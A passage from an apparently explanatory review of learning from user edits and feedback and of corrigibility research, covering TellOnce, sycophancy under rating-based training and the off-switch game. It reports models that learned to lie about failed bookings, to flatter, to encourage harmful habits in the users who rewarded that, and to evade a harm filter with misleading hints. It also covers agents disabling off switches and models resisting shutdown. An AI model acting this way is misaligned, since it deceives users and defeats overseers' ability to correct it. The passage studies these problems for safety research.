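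Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and writing emails, for 200 rounds each, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the user. The simulated user had different preferences for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and emojis for paper abstracts, but the agent didn't know which kind it had. CIPHER reduced the user's editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Agents that inferred a single preference for all summaries caused more editing than an agent that learned nothing, so knowing when a preference applies matters a lot.

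### Three ways to train on edits

A developer with thousands of edits can also retrain the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this. *Supervision* trains the model to imitate the edited text. *Preference learning* trains it to make the edited text more likely relative to the original. *Reward learning* trains a second model to predict the edit distance, then trains the agent to write text with a low predicted distance.

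Their analysis assumes that users edit towards an ideal policy π*, in the sense that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x),

where q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user with task x turns draft y into y′. If the ideal policy writes the short email four times as often as the long one, users turn long into short four times as often as short into long. It follows that the edits obey the exponential choice rule from the earlier sections, with expected editing cost in place of reward.

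They also assume that users have at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal text in one edit. If γ is 0.3, the edited texts are at least 30% closer to the ideal than the drafts were. The value of γ determines how well supervised learning works, because a model that imitates half-corrected emails learns to write half-corrected emails, and more of them won't help. Preference learning doesn't have this limit, because a half-corrected email is still better than the original, but it needs edits that cover the differences between the policies it might learn. Reward learning doesn't need the assumption about how users edit, but it works best when editing effort follows a simple pattern and the original model already produces some good drafts.

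The experiments used the same two tasks, with a different language model as the user. Some simulated users corrected everything they disliked, and others corrected only a random part of it. After training, all the agents faced thorough editors. The table shows edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
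|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervision worked much better for summaries when the editors were thorough. Preference learning was less predictable, and when thorough editors corrected summaries, it did worse than no training. It also tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and although the researchers cut off the repetition, this may have affected the scores. The last method tries each trained model on new requests and increasingly uses the one whose output needs the least editing. It was never the best method, but it was never far behind. Misra and colleagues didn't run reward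 learning because it was too hard to implement, so the case for it is purely theoretical.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that writes notes for support staff, who can edit them. Some edits reflect one person's taste or the needs of one case, so Airbnb trains the system only on edits that a language model and human reviewers judge to be clear improvements. This raised the average quality score from 0.879 to 0.885, a small but statistically significant gain. Airbnb therefore filters out personal taste, which CIPHER tries to learn.

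### When does a correction apply?

An assistant is about to email a client on a Friday when the user says, "Don't email clients on Fridays." The user may mean this client, who doesn't work on Fridays. They may mean this week, because of a holiday. Or they may mean every client and every Friday. The three readings agree about the email in front of the assistant but disagree about later ones:

| Later email | Only this client | Only this week | Always |
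|---|---|---|---|
| Another client, same Friday | Send | Hold | Hold |
| Same client, next Friday | Hold | Send | Hold |
| Another client, next Friday | Send | Send | Hold |

The user's wording helps the assistant choose between the three readings. Suppose they start out equally likely, and somebody who means "always" would phrase it this way 60% of the time, compared with 10% for each narrower meaning. The assistant should then be 75% sure of "always". If it has an email to send to another client next Friday, it should probably hold the email or ask, because it can't unsend it. If the user replies, "No, send that one," this rules out "always" but doesn't distinguish between the other two readings. An email due to the original client next Friday would let the assistant tell those two apart.

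*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a system that turns such corrections into rules. It uses a language model, rather than calculated probabilities, to decide from the user's words whether an instruction should last. The model also records what the user wants, where it applies, and any conditions or exceptions. Every rule needs an exact supporting quotation. For example, "Be detailed this time" changes only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored rule. If the scope is unclear, TellOnce doesn't create a lasting rule.

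The Friday instruction would probably become a general rule, because it refers to clients and Fridays in the plural. If the user later said that one client didn't mind, TellOnce would add this to the rule as an exception instead of storing a conflicting memory.

TellOnce then tries to write a check. Ordinary code can check simple rules, such as a word limit, but this one needs a language model to judge whether the recipient is a client. Before using a check, TellOnce generates three to nine test cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if all the labels agree and the check gives the right results. It would have to run this check before the assistant sends the email, since a later check could only report the mistake. If the available information doesn't show whether the recipient is a client, the check returns "unknown",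 and TellOnce sends the assistant a reminder but doesn't block the email.

### Does the agent follow the rule?

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether checks add anything to simply telling the agent the rules. They took 142 corrections from one person's use of coding agents over about two months and set aside 19 tasks, which tested 29 preferences such as deleting temporary files before finishing. These are the averages for six models:

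| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Rules with a stated scope and a check | 70.1% |

Agents often repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Unlike the problems in the earlier sections, this one occurs when the agent has the right information about what the person wants and still doesn't act on it. The 15-point gain from scopes and checks is substantial, but it comes from one user's preferences and a small set of tasks, and even with checks the agents ignored 30% of the preferences.

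In the main experiments, three simulated users corrected agents during training tasks, and the agents then did new tasks without corrections. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, a benchmark of office-like tasks in changing workspaces, agents broke at least one preference on 39.2% of questions with TellOnce and 81.5% with the best competing method. On a travel-planning benchmark, the figures were 12.6% and 15.6%. Agents completed about as many tasks either way. Giving the travel-planning agent the relevant rules as text already reduced violations to 14.1%, so TellOnce's checks added little there.

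Zhou and colleagues also tested decisions about scope separately, on 192 instructions. The system rejected all 48 that applied only to one task, held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied, and kept 113 of the 120 that should last. But the researchers wrote each instruction to have a definite right answer, unlike "don't email clients on Fridays." As rules accumulated, the share of relevant rules that the system found for a task fell from 93% with 47 rules to 80% with 497.

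### How good are simulated users?

Nearly all of this evidence depends on language models playing the user. Simulation lets researchers test several methods on the same user and know exactly what that user wants. But real people don't have a fixed list of preferences, and a language model can edit in ways a person wouldn't. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts directly, it changed even those that already matched its assigned preferences, so they had to make it decide first whether a draft needed editing.

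Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with five AI researchers at 790 moments, some when a researcher had corrected an agent and some when they hadn't. The simulator identified 95% of the real corrections and gave no feedback at 94% of the other moments. However, its feedback matched the researcher's preference in only 67% of the real corrections. It is therefore much better at predicting when somebody will object than why, and an agent learning preferences needs the reason.

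Misra and colleagues found much the same pattern of results when a different language model played the user. This shows that their agents hadn't merely learned one model's editing habits, though both models worked from the same written preferences. Gao and colleagues had three people edit drafts to fit assigned preferences. CIPHER's drafts needed about twice as much editing as drafts by an agent that was given the preferences. None of these studies shows whether people correct such an agent less after using it for months.

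### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Most chatbot users complain, rephrase the question or move on instead of editing the answer. Researchers have studied these reactions in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, even for this one collection. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of messages after the first, as new attempts at a request that include some feedback. *WildReward* (2026) reports negative feedback in 17% of follow-up messages.

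Much of the disagreement is about what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues include people refining or clarifying their request, while Peng and colleagues look for explicit feedback on the answer. Automatic classifiers also miss a lot of feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 108 conversations by hand and found that the language model they tested detected only 36% of the feedback.

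Praise is rare in all the studies, at about 1% of messages. The reverse was true in the robot and game experiments in the earlier sections, where people gave more praise than blame. Those people knew they were training something, whereas a satisfied chatbot user can leave without saying anything.

Some of the feedback also rewards the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for answering a harmful request it should have refused. Peng and colleagues found users complaining about correct refusals. They corrected 572 such labels in a training set of about 186,000 examples and then trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. It scored a refusal above a harmful answer 90% of the time, compared with 29% without the corrections. But it scored a helpful answer above an unnecessary refusal 72% of the time, compared with 97% without them. Correcting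 a few hundred labels therefore made the model better at favouring correct refusals but worse at rejecting unnecessary ones.

### Does training on reactions help?

Training on user reactions seems to help a little, but much of the measured gain can come from other parts of the training. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In an automated comparison with the original ChatGPT answers, its win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. A model trained on new answers written without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points didn't depend on what users had said. Filtering mattered even more, since training gained only 2.5 points without a reward model to remove bad rewrites.

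Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the answers. Using the content of WildChat complaints improved scores on a benchmark of short questions, compared with training on new answers to randomly chosen requests. It lowered scores on a benchmark of longer, more detailed requests, in one case from 56 to 32. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

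Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message to work out which words in the answer were at fault. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model calculates how likely each word of its answer was originally, and how likely it would have been if the model had seen the complaint in advance. The training signal for each word is

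log [P(word | conversation and follow-up) / P(word | conversation)].

If the probability of an unnecessary word falls from 50% to 5%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. This is a form of credit assignment in which the model's own probabilities indicate which part of the answer the complaint refers to. It depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly and on the complaint being fair.

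After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark of general helpfulness and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a benchmark of instruction-following. A smaller model gained 8 points on the helpfulness benchmark but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. These gains are modest, but they came from data that would otherwise have gone unused.

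### When approval becomes the target

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The ratings were one of several suspected causes, so the episode doesn't show how much harm they caused by themselves.

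In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied ratings in isolation by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage the habit. The model got better ratings by misleading people or telling them what they wanted to hear, whereas Knox and Stone's agents collected praise by repeating loops of actions.

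When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy scenario would reward harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Maximising ratings should produce this behaviour, because a model that can tell the two groups apart can exploit the 2% without losing approval from the 98%. An agent that adapts its tone to each user also relies on the ability to tell users apart.

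The researchers deliberately made some users reward bad answers, and they describe one of their four scenarios as unrealistic. The experiments show how training responds to such users but don't measure how common they are. Still, if 2% of users rewarding bad answers is enough to cause the problem, a company can't dismiss it by showing that most of its users give sensible ratings.

### Do the remedies work?

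Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. The therapy model learned harmful behaviour even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so adding safety data could make a harmful model look safer.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model learned to evade the filter. Instead of lying about the booking, it discouraged users from making one, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter could detect lies more easily than misleading suggestions.

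A developer can instead penalise a specific fault. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned to ask users unnecessary questions. The developers changed its helpfulness reward to penalise padding an answer or withholding one, and the unnecessary questions became less common. That reward didn't come from user ratings. This approach only works for faults that somebody has already noticed.

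Collecting ratings after users have seen the consequences, as Liang and colleagues proposed, should remove the model's incentive to lie about a booking. It would help less with users who remain grateful for bad advice. For them, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers check how the model answers the kinds of users it was trained on. General safety tests may not include any users like the 2%.

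## Why would an agent unsure of its reward accept being stopped?

The methods so far all rely on people being able to correct the agent, whether by pushing an arm, taking the controls or withdrawing a chatbot update. But an agent that maximises a reward may have a reason to prevent this, since it usually can't finish its task once somebody has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so even an agent with no survival instinct can have a reason to avoid being switched off.

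In 2016, Russell and several colleagues proposed to remedy this by building the agent to be unsure what the person wants. If someone then reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the agent's plan is bad, so the agent can do better by letting them press it.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot as two players in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now often call this an *assistance game*. If the person wants coffee, the robot's goal is for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

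Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so a designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. In the paper's example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

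So people who understand the robot have a reason to demonstrate a task in a way that isn't best for the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 500 random rewards. The robot performed better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward.

A person may be unable to correct a robot that doesn't realise they are teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build either a wide shape or a tall one out of blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that thinks the person is ignoring it learns little from this, because someone building the tall shape would do the same half the time. Its belief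 in the wide shape rises from b to 2b / (1 + b). If b is 25%, it rises to only 40%, so the robot puts its block on top and ruins the shape. For any b below 1/3, the person has no move that prevents this.

A robot that expects to be taught reasons instead that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top, which fits only that shape, so a block at the side must mean the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning leads to the best possible result in games where the person loses nothing by signalling. However, the proof assumes that the person chooses their signals the way the robot expects.

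Like the POMDP for pushes, most assistance games are too complex to solve exactly, but approximate methods are improving. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

### What the off switch is worth to the robot

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

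- It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth E[U], the average of U under its belief.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least as high as the value of either other option. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

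Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the bad outcome.

The robot gains from letting the person switch it off because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning were to hit the switch, and were equally likely to do so whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

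### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. They allow a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

That is still better than acting or switching off. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the order changes:

| Robot's choice | 60% sure the action is good | 95% sure |
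|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a person who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

At 95% confidence, the robot expects to lose more from the person blocking good actions than it gains from them blocking bad ones. With these payoffs and this error rate, it defers only if its confidence is between 33% and 89%. Below 33% it switches itself off, and above 89% it acts without deferring.

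An agent can be right not to let someone stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the car's designers would want an adult to be able to stop it even if it was confident it should keep going, in case it was wrong.

A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use the exponential choice rule. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

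σ² · s − |μ| · P(correction).

Here s is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and P(correction) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those corrections came at random, and the first is what it gains because they depend on U. The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of U or as the person's decisions depend less on U.

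### When is obedience worth it?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. They prove that if the robot has a correct model of the person, it can do at least as well by inferring what the person wants as by always obeying. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake.

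In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more by acting on its own judgement.

When the robot's list of features included irrelevant ones, it obeyed more than it should have but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. It obeyed too little when the list was missing features, and could then do worse than the always-obedient robot. For example, a mug-carrying robot that can't represent laptops may dismiss an order to go around one as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

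They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, the robot infers a reward from that order alone and checks whether that reward would lead it to do what the person said. If the check often fails, no reward the robot can represent explains the orders, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the trial period helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

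The check works only for a robot that picks the reward that best fits the orders, ignoring its prior belief. Such a robot follows a first order whenever some reward could justify it, and it acts the same whatever rationality parameter it assumes, since changing the parameter only rescales the weights. The theoretically best robot, which does use its prior, has neither property. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that an approximate method may be safer than the ideal one.

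### When the robot's reward is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that an off switch is meant for cases where something else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the program being correct. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54.

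A robot with this error takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down. It may even learn exactly what the person prefers from the order, but its faulty formula turns that preference into a reason to continue. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than they can gain in the other cases.

Programming the robot to always obey the shutdown order fixes this. The person asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot does something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, the faulty version avoids it and the loss returns.

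A designer could try rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward only matches what the robot would have received by continuing, tiny differences determine whether it keeps the switch. The robot leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but gets rid of it if doing so would bring a slight gain, for instance from reusing the switch's parts.

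Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' trial period would miss. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. During the trial, its predictions of the person's orders look perfect. If shutting down is the better action, the robot passes the trial and then never shuts down.

These examples show that the off-switch result can fail when there are errors, but they don't show how often it would. Carey chose the sizes and probabilities, and a less harmful mistake would leave the person better off with the robot than without it.

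### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files and can see whether the code is old or new. Only the person knows which version of the operating system they have. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

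| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code on version 2 and refuse it on version 1, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So a perfectly helpful assistant may act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

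This benefits the person, but they could struggle to tell such an assistant from one that bypasses them because its reward is wrong. The obvious fixes can also make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions, telling the person their exact version had this effect, though it raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send a short message can have the same effect. If it could tell the person everything it knew, it could always defer at no loss, but that is unrealistic for an assistant that has just read thousands of files.

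Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reports that small changes to these assumptions, or to the assumption that the person is rational, can remove the robot's reason to defer. In the payoff table above, for example, a robot that is 95% sure gains only 1 point by asking a person who is always right, so it acts without asking if the penalty for asking is more than 1 point.

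### What if the robot has nothing left to learn?

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. When it is 60% sure, deferring to the fallible person is worth 3.2, while disabling the switch and learning the truth by watching and asking questions is worth 6, minus the loss from the delay.

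The person benefits if the robot reaches the right answer, but the robot may learn everything it can and still be wrong. Suppose the mug-carrying robot has worked out exactly how high the person likes the mug, but its model has no feature for laptops. When the person reaches for the switch because the coffee is above a laptop, the robot learns nothing and concludes that they are making a mistake. A robot that expects to reach this point may also have a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can act on its conclusions later.

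Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange in which Russell replies to Yudkowsky that a robot can become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero. Russell says that as long as the robot is unsure, it will act cautiously and ask permission. He adds that if the reward it learns is only slightly wrong, so that the person gets 99.9% of the possible benefit, they are probably still much better off than without the robot.

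Yudkowsky answers that the robot can stop listening before it is certain. It does so once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth collecting, and then maximises the average of the rewards it still considers possible. He believes this average would be far from what people value under any learning rule we currently know how to write. He agrees that a good enough rule would produce a robot nobody needs to stop, but argues that this doesn't help if the rule contains a mistake.

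They disagree mainly about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. The earlier section on misreading people gives some reason to worry that it could, because a robot can become very confident in the best of several wrong hypotheses. Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty can't replace a good model of what people want. His argument is a weaker objection to using assistance games for today's robots, which could still learn much more from the people around them.

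### Keeping the robot uncertain

One reply is that designers could keep the robot from losing all relevant uncertainty, either by giving it a much wider range of possible rewards or by having it assume that people's preferences change. Losey and O'Malley's filter takes the second approach, so its uncertainty never falls to zero.

Considering a wider range of possible rewards takes more computation. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible reward is intractable, so designers will need shortcuts, each of which could contain an error. A little remaining uncertainty may not be enough either, as the robot that was 95% sure shows. The person must also be able to resolve the uncertainty. If the robot can't learn anything about what it is unsure of from the person's decision, it has no reason to wait for that decision.

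Designers could instead make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this made the robot defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

### Making deference a separate rule

Another reply is to have the robot accept correction whether or not it expects to benefit. In the example where it is 95% sure, always deferring to the fallible person loses 8.5 − 7.4 = 1.1 points per decision if its confidence is justified. But if the true probability is 60%, deferring gains 3.2 − (−2) = 5.2 points. The rule is worthwhile if there is more than about a 17% chance that the robot is overconfident in this way. If the bad outcome is −40 instead of −20, a 2.5% chance is enough. This is a strong argument for the rule when mistakes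 could be very harmful.

Carey suggests a small module that watches for shutdown orders and can override everything else. It would be simple enough for engineers to verify, but the rest of the robot must have no reason to remove it, and Carey doesn't say how to achieve this. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in Garber and colleagues' game. The drawback is that no amount of success at the task can outweigh the other goals. The proof also assumes that the agent already has these goals and doesn't show how to train one that does.

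*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve the person, and that building such an agent is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines an assistance game with preferences that don't rank every pair of options. An agent that ranks every pair has to evade shutdown whenever evading ranks higher, but an agent with no preference between shutting down and continuing isn't forced to. The drawback is that this approach gives up the standard theory of rational choice, which most of the methods in the earlier sections rely on.

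Developers could also train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce an agent that stays correctable. This is easier than writing down a correct set of goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay correctable in situations unlike its training.

Researchers have begun to test how current language models respond to shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recorded runs into such tests, cites Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), who found that some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. These tests don't directly check the off-switch result, which concerns agents designed to be unsure of their reward.

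A rule about deference also has to specify when it applies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. A self-driving car on a motorway should pull over before it switches off, and it should ignore a shutdown request from a toddler. Each exception makes the rule more sensible but requires another judgement that the car could get wrong.
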